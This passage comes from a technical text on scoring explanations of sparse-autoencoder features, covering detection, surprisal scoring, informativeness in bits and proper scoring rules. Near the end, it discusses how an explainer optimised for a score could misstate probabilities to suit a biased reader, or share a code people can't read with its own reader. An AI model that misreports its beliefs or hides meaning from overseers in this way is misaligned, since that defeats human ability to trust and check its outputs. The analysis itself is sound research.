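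- Purity measures whether the feature's strong activations occur only on texts that express the concept.
- Faithfulness measures whether changing the feature's value makes the model write more about the concept.

One feature fires on the idiom "under one's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because natural texts that strongly activated the feature did contain the word "belt". Clarity was low because a language model asked to write about belts will mostly write about clothing, which doesn't activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a similar case from a newer system, a feature with the public label "web development instructions". Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, but texts written from a narrower description, which named the programming language Dart and some of its core objects, activated it strongly. This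 example is hand-picked, but it shows that a label can get the topic right and still be no use for predicting when the feature fires.

Metrics based on generated texts have the opposite weakness, because they can miss a description that is too specific. If the drug feature's description were only "ibuprofen", every text written from it would probably activate the feature, and clarity would be high. Clarity is a rescaled version of a metric that failed the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that any evaluation of this kind has incomplete labels, because it counts only the generated texts as containing the concept. They recommend combining it with a measure of recall on existing data.

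The other FADE scores partly fill this gap. Puri and colleagues applied them to published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained on descriptions that did well in simulation. The 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity. Low purity usually means that a feature also responds strongly to something the description leaves out. This problem is visible when purity is scored separately, but is easy to miss in a single score if the other results are good.

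Another option is to choose harder existing texts. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and that silent sentences similar to the firing ones are better at proving them wrong. For the drug feature, such sentences might describe a hospital visit, a symptom or a dose of plant food. Suppose a reader with the description "words to do with medicine" accepts 80 of 100 such sentences, as well as all 100 firing texts. Detection accuracy then falls from 98% to 60%. A reader with the precise description might accept 10 of the silent sentences and 90 of the firing texts, for an accuracy of 90%.

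A score on similar texts depends on how similar they are, so it can't be compared with a score on random texts or used to estimate how often the description would be wrong in practice. It is good for choosing between descriptions of the same feature. Testing on similar texts also helps with features that seem to represent something abstract. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that supposed "reasoning" features may respond to cues that tend to accompany reasoning. They test this by injecting tokens into texts and having a language model look for counterexamples. For example, a feature that fires on the word "therefore" would look like a reasoning feature in an ordinary comparison between proofs and recipes, but a recipe containing "therefore" would show that it responds to the word.

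A researcher can estimate how a description performs on all inputs by oversampling the informative ones and then correcting for the oversampling. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) develops this method for image models. Having three people label every image for one neuron and one description would cost about $600. A small uniform sample is cheap but may contain no image that fits the description, which makes the correlation impossible to calculate.

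They therefore used importance sampling. An image-and-text model that needs little compute first estimates which images fit the description. An image's chance of selection depends on the product of the neuron's value and this estimate, after subtracting the average from each and rescaling. The product is largest when the neuron fires strongly and the description seems to fit. It is also larger for images that seem to fit while the neuron is silent than for images with neither property. Each answer gets a weight equal to the image's chance of selection in a uniform sample divided by its actual chance, so an image that was 50 times as likely to be picked counts a fiftieth as much. The mix of top and random inputs has no such correction, which is why its score shifts toward recall.

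This sampling method reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. The raters also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. For a concept present in one image in 1,000, a single rater with that error rate would wrongly accept about 130 images for every correct one. Oikarinen and colleagues combined several ratings with a prior probability that the concept was present, which cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. In the published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), they call the sampling method model-guided importance sampling. It should also work for language models, where a small model could make the first guesses, but these experiments were all on images.

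### When the feature is at fault

A description can produce false positives even when no better short description exists. For example, a feature might fire on most harmful requests but miss some for no reason that anyone can put into words. The description "harmful requests" would then have lower precision.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate the two problems by leaving descriptions out. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In this section's terms, sensitivity is the precision a feature would have with a perfect description.

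They measured 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most were quite sensitive. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the generated texts, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't explain these failures. People who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

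Only 82 of the 1,347 features (6%) were insensitive, though Tian and colleagues call them "many". The true share could be higher because they excluded features that fired too rarely or didn't fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of features in SAEs of this size and probably favored simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew wider. But for most features in this sample, a low precision score is more likely to come from the description than from the feature. In early trials, adding an automatic description to the prompt made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers attributed this to descriptions sometimes being too general and imprecise.

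A score can also be misleading because the language model doing the test misapplies the explanation. In a project for the SPAR research program, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked automatic explanations of 50 Gemma features by hand and found 19 inadequate, seven of them because they were too broad or too narrow. Experts then wrote more careful explanations, but on 27 features these averaged 58% on detection, compared with 85% for the automatic ones. For one feature, the automatic explanation "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%, while the expert version, which added "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A researcher who chose by this score would pick the narrower explanation. Yet every text containing "so far" fits both explanations, so the model should have accepted those texts either way. Unless the feature often fails to activate on the added phrases, the model probably handled the longer explanation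 badly. Parkhamchuk and Payne similarly thought that the qualifications confused the scorer.

### What yes-or-no scoring loses

Precision, recall, F1, IoU, detection and fuzzing don't account for how strongly a feature fires. In the ibuprofen sentence, the drug feature had a value of 8 on "ibuprofen" and 2 on "mg". The explanation "mainly units of measurement, and weakly the names of drugs" reverses these strengths. But it predicts firing on the same tokens as the correct explanation, so the two should get the same score if a reader only answers yes or no.

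Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested explanation scores on 80 synthetic features. For each feature, they compared the correct explanation with a version that swapped the inputs causing high and medium activation but kept the same overall set of activating inputs. For their own score, a language model sees three texts, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activation ranges, and ranks them by activation using only the explanation. The score is the share of questions where the model gets the order exactly right. This score rated the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. A score that sorts activation strengths into fixed bins did so for 67, and yes-or-no or fuzzing-style scores did so for at most 22.

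The poor result for yes-or-no scores is unsurprising because the test was designed so that only strength mattered. It shows that these scores can't detect this kind of mistake, but the test doesn't measure how often the mistake occurs in real explanations. The fixed bins probably did worse than ranking because they divide up the range below a feature's maximum, so one extreme value can push most of the others into the same bin.

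Zhang and Wang also object that yes-or-no tests fail for rare features. If a feature fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, a random sample may contain neither. Any explanation then looks perfect if the reader always answers "does not fire". This is a fair criticism of random sampling, but a detection test already avoids the problem if it uses equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and where it does not. Ranking can expose an overly general explanation only if the low-activation texts include some that fit the explanation but do not make the feature fire.

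On real features from more than 600 SAEs, the language model got the exact order right for about 62% of questions on the features that contributed most to the total activation, and 64% on the rest. Random ordering would be right about 17% of the time. Correlation also takes activation strength into account, and unlike ranking, it has passed both sanity checks, as long as the sample isn't weighted toward the top activations.

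## Measuring how much a true statement says

Precision and recall don't apply to an explanation of a single activation, so researchers need another way to check whether it is empty. One option is to count how many other activations the explanation would also be true of. An explanation that fits few of them is more informative than one that fits nearly all of them, and the logarithm of the count is a convenient measure.

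### Informativeness in bits

The informativeness of a claim *c* is minus the logarithm of the share of the reference population that the claim is true of:

*I*(*c*) = −log₂ *μ*(*c*)

Here *μ*(*c*) is the share of the population that claim *c* fits, and base 2 gives the result in bits. A claim that is true of everything in the population has 0 bits, and each additional bit halves the share it fits. In the example of the model that was multiplying 19 by 21, the population is activations from its reasoning about many kinds of problems, and the shares are invented.

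| Claim | Share it is true of | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is working on a problem." | 95% | 0.07 bits |
| "The model is multiplying two numbers." | 2% | 5.6 bits |
| "The model is multiplying 19 by 21." | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

All three claims are true, but in bits the claim about working on a problem is worth almost nothing.

Karl Popper argued in *Logik der Forschung* (1934) that a scientific statement has more content the more it forbids, and is therefore less probable. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel measured this content in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), using simple formal languages in which one can list every possible state of the world. Suppose a language can describe only three people, each as male or female and as young or old. It has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 complete descriptions. If all of them are equally probable, "the first person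 is male" is true in 32 of them and carries 1 bit, while a complete description carries 6 bits.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel defined a second measure, one minus the probability. It gives the claims in the table 0.05, 0.98 and 0.9999, so it barely separates the claim about multiplying in general from the one about multiplying 19 by 21. The logarithm separates them more clearly, which is one reason to prefer it for explanations that are already fairly precise.

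Bar-Hillel and Carnap used logical probabilities, which came from the language itself, before any observation (The Informational Turn, *Bar-Hillel and Carnap's Account of Semantic Information*). *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* instead uses a probability that a researcher can estimate by sampling. It defines *μ*(*c*) as the probability that an account *c* is true of an activation drawn from a chosen distribution, and proposes −log *μ*(*c*) as the account's informativeness. For a finite sample, it also allows 1 / (1 + *n*) as the measure, where *n* is the number of sampled activations that the account is true of.

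The two formulas rank claims in the same order, but the count-based one depends on sample size. A claim true of 20 activations out of 1,000 scores 1/21, or about 0.048. If the sample grows to 10,000 and the claim still fits 2% of it, the score drops to 0.005, although the claim is no less informative. The logarithmic score stays at 5.6 bits. Unlike the count-based formula, the logarithmic one also gives exactly 0 to a claim that is true of everything.

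A researcher can estimate the share by having a language model check the claim against a random sample. At the prices Paulo and colleagues list for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, checking one explanation against 1,000 short texts costs about six cents, though longer transcripts would cost more.

It is hard to measure how informative a claim is when it fits few activations. If a claim fits none of 1,000 sampled activations, the researcher can conclude only that its share is probably below 0.3%, which means at least 8.4 bits. The judge's errors also limit how many bits can be measured. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the activations that a claim doesn't fit, a claim that is true of 1 in 10,000 will seem true of about 1%, and will be measured at 6.6 bits instead of 13.3. These estimates can identify uninformative explanations quite reliably, but they can't rank very precise ones without a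 very accurate judge.

### Cases that the formula gets wrong

"The model is adding and is not adding" is true of no activation, so its share is 0 and its informativeness is infinite. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this consequence, arguing that a contradiction asserts too much to be true and that their measure was not meant to imply truth. Philosophers now call it the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox, and some avoid it by not counting false statements as information.

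Like a contradiction, an ordinary false claim can score as more informative than a true one, and it is harder to spot. If 1% of activations come from problems about arranging letters, the false claim "the model is arranging the letters of a word" has 6.6 bits, while the true claim that the model is multiplying has 5.6. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* therefore treats truth as a separate condition. A verbalizer should choose the most informative account that is true of the activation.

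This rule is hard to turn into a score because a verbalizer can't be certain which accounts are true. The score has to penalize false claims, by an amount that depends on the verbalizer's confidence. Suppose there were no penalty, and a claim earned its bits if true and nothing if false. If the verbalizer assigned a 90% probability to the model multiplying and 100% to it processing text, the expected scores for those claims would be 0.9 × 5.6 = 5.1 bits and 0 bits, so saying nothing would no longer be the best policy. But if it assigned a 40% probability to the numbers being 19 and 21, asserting this would have an expected score of 0.4 × 13.3 = 5.3 bits. The verbalizer would then be rewarded for a guess that is more likely wrong than right.

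Explanations usually contain several claims. Adding up their bits gives the correct total only if the claims are independent, meaning that the share of cases where both hold is the product of their separate shares. The three claims in the table add up to 19.0 bits, but the claim that the model is multiplying 19 by 21 implies the other two, so an explanation that states all three has only 13.3 bits.

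Partial overlap is more common and easier to miss. Suppose "the model is about to check its result" is true of 5% of all activations, or 4.3 bits, but of 40% of those in which the model is multiplying. Once a reader knows the model is multiplying, the claim about checking adds only −log₂ 0.4 = 1.3 bits. Together the two claims are worth 7.0 bits, rather than the 10.0 bits their separate scores add up to. If a researcher scores each sentence separately, a long explanation that makes the same point in slightly different ways can therefore look much more informative than it is. Two claims that are true together less often than chance would predict are worth more than the sum of their separate scores, and if they are never true together, they contradict each other.

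The value also depends on the reference population. If "the model is doing arithmetic" is true of 1 in 500 activations from random web text, it carries 9.0 bits in that population. In transcripts of arithmetic problems, where it is true of 98% of activations, it carries only 0.03 bits. A sufficiently varied population makes almost any explanation look informative. The safest choice is probably the set of cases that the reader will have to tell apart. For an auditor of a customer-service model, that would be activations from other customer-service conversations.

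A true claim can also carry many bits without telling readers what they want to know, because bits only measure how far the claim narrows the population. If the third word of the prompt is "kettle" in 1 case out of 10,000, then mentioning it provides 13.3 bits, exactly as much as naming the two numbers that the model is multiplying. It would help a reader pick out the right activation from a large set, but it wouldn't help anyone predict what the model will write next unless the kettle matters to the problem.

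The measure also assumes that the reader works out every consequence of a claim. "The model has just written 399" and "the model has just written the product of 3, 7 and 19" are true of the same activations, so they have the same number of bits, even though a person who doesn't stop to multiply would learn more from the first.

### Three quantities called surprisal

The surprisal of an event is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the informativeness of a claim is the surprisal of finding it true of a randomly chosen member of the population. Interpretability researchers also use the word for two other quantities. All three involve an explanation and a logarithm, but they can give very different results:

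- The rarity of the claim, −log *μ*(*c*), depends on how many members of the population the claim is true of.
- The improbability of the wording, −log *p*(*z*), depends on how likely a language model is to produce the explanation *z* word for word.
- The drop in a text's surprisal, log *p*(*x*|*z*) − log *p*(*x*), depends on how much easier it becomes for a language model to predict a text *x* after reading *z*.

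The improbability of an explanation's wording is a poor measure of how informative it is. If each token of a vague explanation carries about 3 bits, a 10-token version has about 30 bits and a 100-token version about 300, even if the longer one only adds padding. Replacing common words with rarer synonyms also raises the total without changing the claim.

The probability that a language model assigns to an explanation is useful when a researcher compares the same wording in two situations, because the effects of length and style then largely cancel. Paulo and colleagues do this in intervention scoring, which tests explanations of what a feature does to the model's output. They have the model continue a text once normally and once with the feature's value changed. They then measure the probability that a second model, the scorer, assigns to the explanation given each continuation. The score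 is the average of log *p*(explanation | changed text) − log *p*(explanation | normal text).

One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, makes the model write words related to reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Its detection score was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The explanation "words related to reputation" should be more probable given the text changed by the feature than given the normal text. The explanation "ordinary English text" would fit both about equally well, so it would score close to zero on this comparison.

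Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, measured by how much they shift the model's next-token probabilities. A strong enough intervention can make a model produce the same output every time, which is easy to describe. At a fixed strength, their explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Features with low fuzzing scores also tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features that look hard to explain only needed an explanation of their effects.

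The drop in a text's surprisal is closely related to how rare the claim is. Suppose an ideal reader assigns a probability to every possible text, and the texts that fit an explanation have a total probability of *μ*. When the reader learns that the explanation is true of the text, they rule out all the others and divide the probability of each remaining text by *μ*, so that the total is 1 again. This makes each remaining text exactly −log₂ *μ* bits less surprising. An explanation with a *μ* of 1/32 lowers surprisal by 5 bits, and one with a *μ* of 1/1,000 lowers it by about 10. Real language models don't update their probabilities this exactly, but the calculation shows why a broad explanation should help them less.

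### Surprisal scoring, step by step

Paulo and colleagues built a score for feature explanations on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The scorer is a base language model, Llama 3.1 70B, which predicts text and has no training as a chat assistant. Its prompt contains several example descriptions, each followed by matching sentences, such as "Text related to banking and financial institutions" and some sentences about banks.
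2. The researcher adds the explanation *z* and then a text *x*, and records log *p*(*x*|*z*), the log probability of the whole text.
3. The researcher repeats this with a fixed dummy explanation, "Various unrelated sentences", in place of *z*.
4. The difference between the two log probabilities is the information value of the explanation for that text. Subtracting the dummy result corrects for the fact that some texts are harder to predict than others.
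5. The researcher does this for 100 texts that activate the feature and 100 that don't. The final score is the AUC, calculated from the information values.

The invented drug feature shows how this plays out. The table gives each text's surprisal in bits, with the information value in brackets.

| Text | Dummy | "names of drugs in dosing instructions" | "words to do with medicine" |
|---|---|---|---|
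| "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day" (feature fires) | 60 | 50 (+10) | 55 (+5) |
| "The match ended in a draw" (silent) | 40 | 44 (−4) | 43 (−3) |
| "She waited an hour to see the doctor" (silent) | 45 | 46 (−1) | 39 (+6) |

The precise explanation saves 10 bits on the ibuprofen sentence and the vague one saves 5. A measure of informativeness should detect this difference, but the AUC uses only the order of the information values. Both explanations rank the ibuprofen sentence above the football sentence, so both would get a perfect score if all the silent texts were like the football sentence. Only the sentence about the doctor lowers the vague explanation's score, and random web text contains few such sentences. The AUC therefore has the same weakness here as in the sanity checks for rare features.

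An entirely empty explanation would score badly. "Text written in English" makes activating texts and other English texts easier to predict by about the same amount, so its AUC should be close to 0.5. Surprisal scoring can therefore detect a Barnum description of a feature, but it easily misses one that is merely too broad. Reporting the average number of bits saved on activating texts alongside the AUC would keep some of the lost information, although that average also depends on how well the scorer uses explanations.

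Surprisal scoring agreed poorly with most alternatives. Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found that surprisal scores had a rank correlation of 0.62 with detection, 0.30 with fuzzing and 0.15 with simulation. Their correlation with human ratings was 0.34, about half that of fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues believe the setup could be improved, and recommend fuzzing and detection for routine use.

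Surprisal scoring agreed most closely with embedding scoring, at 0.79. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and each text into vectors, then checks whether activating texts lie closer to the explanation than other texts do. This mostly gives an explanation a high score for having the right topic, and surprisal scoring probably does the same. The explanation "names of drugs" makes every medical word in a text a little more probable, including words on which the feature doesn't fire. Fuzzing and simulation depend on the exact tokens, which would explain why they agree so little with surprisal scoring.

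These correlations don't show that surprisal scoring is bad at detecting vague explanations. Nobody asked the human raters about vagueness, so even a score that penalized vagueness perfectly might correlate poorly with their ratings. A better test would be to broaden good explanations and check whether their scores drop.

### Asking a judge how specific an explanation is

A cheaper approach, which the studies of activation oracles relied on, is to have a language model judge how specific an explanation is.

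The clearest evidence on what such ratings measure comes from a neighboring field. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images into two, three or four candidate classes and explain their choices. The explanations are about pictures, not about network internals, but the study separates two properties that people often treat as one. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking Mini, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on both:

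- Specificity is the share of the features mentioned that are "precise, concrete, and non-generic". The judge considers only the image at hand.
- Local discriminativeness is the share of the features mentioned that set the chosen class apart from the other candidates.

Three researchers rated 192 of the explanations by hand, with two ratings for each. The judge's ratings agreed reasonably well with theirs, with rank correlations of 0.61 for specificity and 0.66 for discriminativeness. Average discriminativeness fell from 3.86 with two candidate classes to 3.40 with four, but none of the other eight ratings, including specificity, fell significantly.

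The definitions predict this result. "Four legs and brown fur" is an equally concrete description whether the alternative is an airplane or another breed of dog, but it only helps rule out the airplane. Discriminativeness was also more closely related than specificity to whether the classification was correct. Its correlation was between 0.30 and 0.35 for three of the four explanation formats, compared with about 0.13 to 0.18 for specificity.

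A specificity rating is mainly a judgment about wording. "The text contains the letter e" is exact and concrete, but it conveys almost no information because it is true of nearly every English text. "The number is odd" is just as exact and conveys about 1 bit in a population of random whole numbers. A judge with common sense might mark both down, but it would be relying on its own impression of the population. That impression is probably good for English text, but it may be little more than a guess for the activations of a particular model at a particular layer.

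Specificity ratings also depend on the judge. When Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues used a second model, which also saw the labeled example images, its ratings were about half a point higher on average, and its ranking correlated with the first judge's at 0.56. An average of 3.8 from one study therefore can't be compared with an average of 3.4 from another that used a different judge.

Direct ratings are still good enough to filter out obviously generic explanations, or to compare two versions of an explainer using the same judge and the same cases. They can replace a person skimming the explanations for these purposes, but they can't replace counting how many texts in a reference population a claim fits. Counting is practical for claims that a judge can check. It is also easier for the judge, since deciding whether a claim fits one text takes less knowledge than deciding how many texts it would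 fit.

When a claim can't be checked, the only way to measure how informative it is is to have a judge rate it. A judge may well rate "the model finds the symmetry of the two numbers satisfying" as highly specific, but the rating is evidence only about the sentence's style.

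## Scoring an explanation by the forecasts it supports

Researchers can also measure how informative an explanation is by having a reader make forecasts from it and scoring them against what happened. The reader states a probability for something the researchers can check, such as whether a feature fires on a new text. An empty explanation gives the reader no reason to change its forecast, and a false one should make the forecast worse, so a single score can penalize both. This only works if the scoring rule doesn't reward the reader for exaggerating its confidence.

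### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* gets the best expected score by stating *p*. It is strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. Dalkey (1992), in *Entropy and Belief Networks*, calls this the "honesty condition".

Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward a reader for overstating its confidence. Suppose a reader believes that a feature has a 60% chance of firing on a text, and its score is the probability it gave to whatever happened. Stating 60% has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while stating 100% has an expected score of 0.6.

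Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes two popular rules that are strictly proper. If *q* is the stated probability that the feature fires, they are:

- The log score, which is log₂ *q* if the feature fires and log₂(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0, and all others are negative.
- The Brier score, which is (*q* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.

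The proof for the log score is short. A reader who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). Subtracting the expected score for stating *p* leaves

*p* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The natural logarithm of any positive number *x* is at most *x* − 1, and equals it only when *x* is 1. The expression is therefore at most (*q* − *p*) + (*p* − *q*) = 0, and it reaches 0 only if *q* = *p*. Using base 2 rescales the expression without changing this result. In the example, the honest forecast of 60% has an expected score of −0.97 bits, and an exaggerated forecast of 90% has an expected score of −1.42 bits.

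*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) decomposes the expected Brier score of a forecast *q* into (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability. The forecast affects only the squared term, so the expected score is lowest when *q* = *p*.

The log and Brier scores penalize extreme forecasts very differently. As Greenberg warns, a forecaster who is certain and wrong gets an infinite log penalty, and one very bad forecast can outweigh many good ones. Researchers can limit this by keeping forecasts within a range, for example 0.1% to 99.9%. The Brier score never exceeds 1, but it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If a feature fires after a forecast of 1%, the Brier score is 0.980, and after a forecast of 0.1% it is 0.998, while the log scores are −6.6 and −10.0 bits. Most SAE features rarely fire, so most forecasts about them should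 be small, and the log score is probably the better choice.

### A feature that fires on 10 texts in 1,000

An explanation's gain is the reader's average score with the explanation, minus the average score from always forecasting the base rate. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 English texts, all of them about product recalls. Always forecasting 1% scores −6.64 bits on each firing text and −0.0145 bits on each silent one, or −0.081 bits on average. A perfect forecast scores 0, so no explanation can gain more than 0.081 bits per text.

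The table compares five descriptions of this feature. In the first four rows, the reader's forecasts match how often the feature fires. In the last row, the reader trusts a wrong description. For accuracy, any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes".

| Description | Texts it fits (firing) | Forecast if it fits / if not | Accuracy | Log gain, bits per text | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
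| "The text is in English" | 1,000 (10) | 1% / none | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| "Products for sale" | 100 (10) | 10% / 0% | 99% | 0.034 | 0.09 |
| "Warnings about faulty products" | 20 (9) | 45% / 0.1% | 99% | 0.050 | 0.40 |
| "Product recalls" | 10 (10) | 100% / 0% | 100% | 0.081 | 1 |
| "Job advertisements" | 20 (0) | 90% / 0.1% | 97% | −0.087 | −1.64 |

"The text is in English" leaves the forecast at 1% and gains nothing, while the wrong description loses more bits than a perfect one could gain. The description about faulty products raises the forecast from 1% to 45% on the nine firing texts it fits, gaining 5.5 bits on each. It loses 3.3 bits on the one firing text it misses and 0.8 bits on each of the 11 silent texts it fits. It gains 0.013 bits on each of the other 979 texts. Its total gain is 49.6 bits, or 0.050 per text.

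The last column shows the Brier skill score, the usual way to express a gain in Brier score. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the reader's Brier score to the base-rate forecast's. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to language models' forecasts. The skill score ranks the descriptions here in the same order as the log gain, but "products for sale" achieves only 9% of the possible improvement, compared with 42% under the log rule. This is because ruling out 900 texts improves many small forecasts, and those improvements have little effect on the Brier score.

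Accuracy can't distinguish the first three descriptions. A reader who always answers "doesn't fire" is right 99% of the time, and forecasts of 10% or 45% lead to the same answers. Answering "yes" to all 20 texts about faulty products would produce 12 mistakes rather than 10, making the useful description look slightly worse than the empty one. Recall and precision would show the difference, but they ignore how confident the reader was.

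Correlation also doesn't depend on how confident the forecasts are. For the description about faulty products, the forecasts in the table have a correlation of 0.63 with the outcomes and a log gain of 0.050 bits. Forecasts of 99% and 0.1% have the same correlation but a log gain of −0.004 bits, and forecasts of 2% and 1% have the same correlation but a log gain of 0.009 bits. This is because correlation rescales both series to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them, as the formula in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) shows. The rescaling removes any information about whether the forecasts were too high or too extreme. Simulation scoring still uses correlation in recent pipelines such as the one in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), where the reader predicts activations from 0 to 10 rather than probabilities.

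The log score can also handle more than two outcomes. A reader could assign probabilities to "silent", "weak" and "strong", and the score would be the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct outcome. An explanation that swapped strong and weak activations would score lower, even though it predicts firing on the right tokens. Zhang and Wang found that yes-or-no scores usually don't detect this mistake.

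### The gain as mutual information

A reader is calibrated if the feature fires on a share *q* of the texts to which the reader gives a probability of *q*. For such a reader, the average log score on those texts is *q* log *q* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *q*), which is minus the entropy of the outcome. Averaged over all the texts, this is −*H*(*Y*|*Q*), where *Y* is the outcome and *Q* is the forecast. The base-rate forecast scores −*H*(*Y*), so the gain is

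*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Q*) = *I*(*Y*; *Q*),

the mutual information between the outcome and the forecast. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the forecasts say nothing about the outcome. In the example, *H*(*Y*) is 0.081 bits and the description about faulty products reduces the uncertainty to 0.031.

A researcher can calculate mutual information without a reader. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) measures it between a neuron's activations and yes-or-no labels for a concept. However, mutual information doesn't distinguish positive from negative relationships, so a description that fits all the texts where a feature is inactive, and no others, has as much mutual information with the feature as a perfect description. The forecasts of a reader who believed it would score very badly, so scoring actual forecasts is better for catching false explanations.

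Even a proper scoring rule can rank descriptions wrongly if the sample's base rate differs from the real one. Suppose the researcher tests the same descriptions on equal numbers of texts where the feature fires and texts where it doesn't, as detection scoring does, and the reader adjusts its forecasts to the new base rate of 50%. The available information is then 1 bit per text. The reader gains 0.72 bits from "warnings about faulty products" and 0.77 from "products for sale", so the vaguer description scores higher, as the vaguer one also did in the detection test of the drug feature. The researcher needs to sample at the real base rate or weight the results to match it.

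### Does a proper rule solve the problem?

Under several assumptions about the explainer, the reader and the outcome, a high score seems to require an explanation that is both true and informative. A calibrated reader gains nothing from an empty explanation, and it gains more when the explanation gives it more information about the outcome. Because the scoring rule is proper, the reader can't improve its expected score by exaggerating.

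A proper scoring rule gives the reader a reason to forecast honestly, but the explainer doesn't make the forecast. If the explainer wants the reader to score well, its best message is the one that brings the reader's forecast closest to the explainer's own belief. An honest message does this only if the reader takes it at face value. For example, if a cautious reader halves every percentage it reads, an explainer who believes the feature fires on 45% of some group of texts should write "90%".

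Oikarinen and Weng point out that if the same model writes and reads the explanations, it could score well by using a code that people can't interpret, or by misunderstanding a concept in the same way in both roles. They recommend using different models for the two roles, which makes a shared misunderstanding less likely but doesn't rule it out. These problems become more serious when the score is also the explainer's training reward.

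**Calibration.** If the reader is overconfident, a good explanation can look useless. With the description about faulty products, a reader that forecasts 45% gains 0.050 bits per text, one that forecasts 95% gains 0.021, and one that forecasts 99% loses 0.004. Language models can be this overconfident. In *Predictive Credit*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model forecast how changes to machine-learning experiments would affect the results. In one set of experiments, ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time contained it about half the time, whether or not the model had read an explanation.

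*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* uses a calibration check that goes back to Alan Turing. The odds that the reader gave against what happened should average 1 across the forecasts. For the 20 texts about faulty products, a forecast of 45% gives (9 × 55/45 + 11 × 45/55) / 20 = 1, while a forecast of 99% gives about 54. A reader who always forecasts the base rate passes this test, so calibration alone isn't evidence that an explanation was useful.

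Researchers can recalibrate a reader by fitting an adjustment to its probabilities on separate examples with known answers. Oikarinen and Weng did this for a model that judges whether an image contains a concept, fitting two parameters by minimizing the log penalty. Researchers should use the same adjustment for every explanation. If they fitted a new one for each, the adjustment would lower the reader's forecasts for texts that fit "job advertisements", and that false description would gain 0.0003 bits instead of losing 0.087. Correlation needs no recalibration, which is an advantage if the reader's probabilities are poor and the researcher only wants to rank explanations.

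How much calibration matters also depends on what the reader will do with the forecast. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) shows that any decision with known payoffs has an equivalent proper scoring rule, which scores a forecast by the payoff of the decision that would be best if the forecast were right. For example, an auditor might inspect a text whenever the forecast chance of a feature firing is above 10%. The resulting rule is proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts of 45% and 99% both lead to an inspection and so get the same score.

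A reader can sometimes forecast well without using the explanation. When asked what a model will answer, the reader can often work it out from the question, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that language-model readers can bypass explanations. Test material for features can also contain clues, even though a reader without the explanation doesn't know which feature it is predicting. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token of a snippet is marked. On 500 GPT-2 features, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations. The base rate is therefore often too weak a baseline. An alternative to using a stronger baseline is to withhold the source text so that the reader has to predict from the explanation, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking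 Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) does for natural language autoencoders.

**What the reader can extract.** A text can contain information that a particular reader can't use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory the messages contain the sender's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone else. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors:

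*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y*|*X*)

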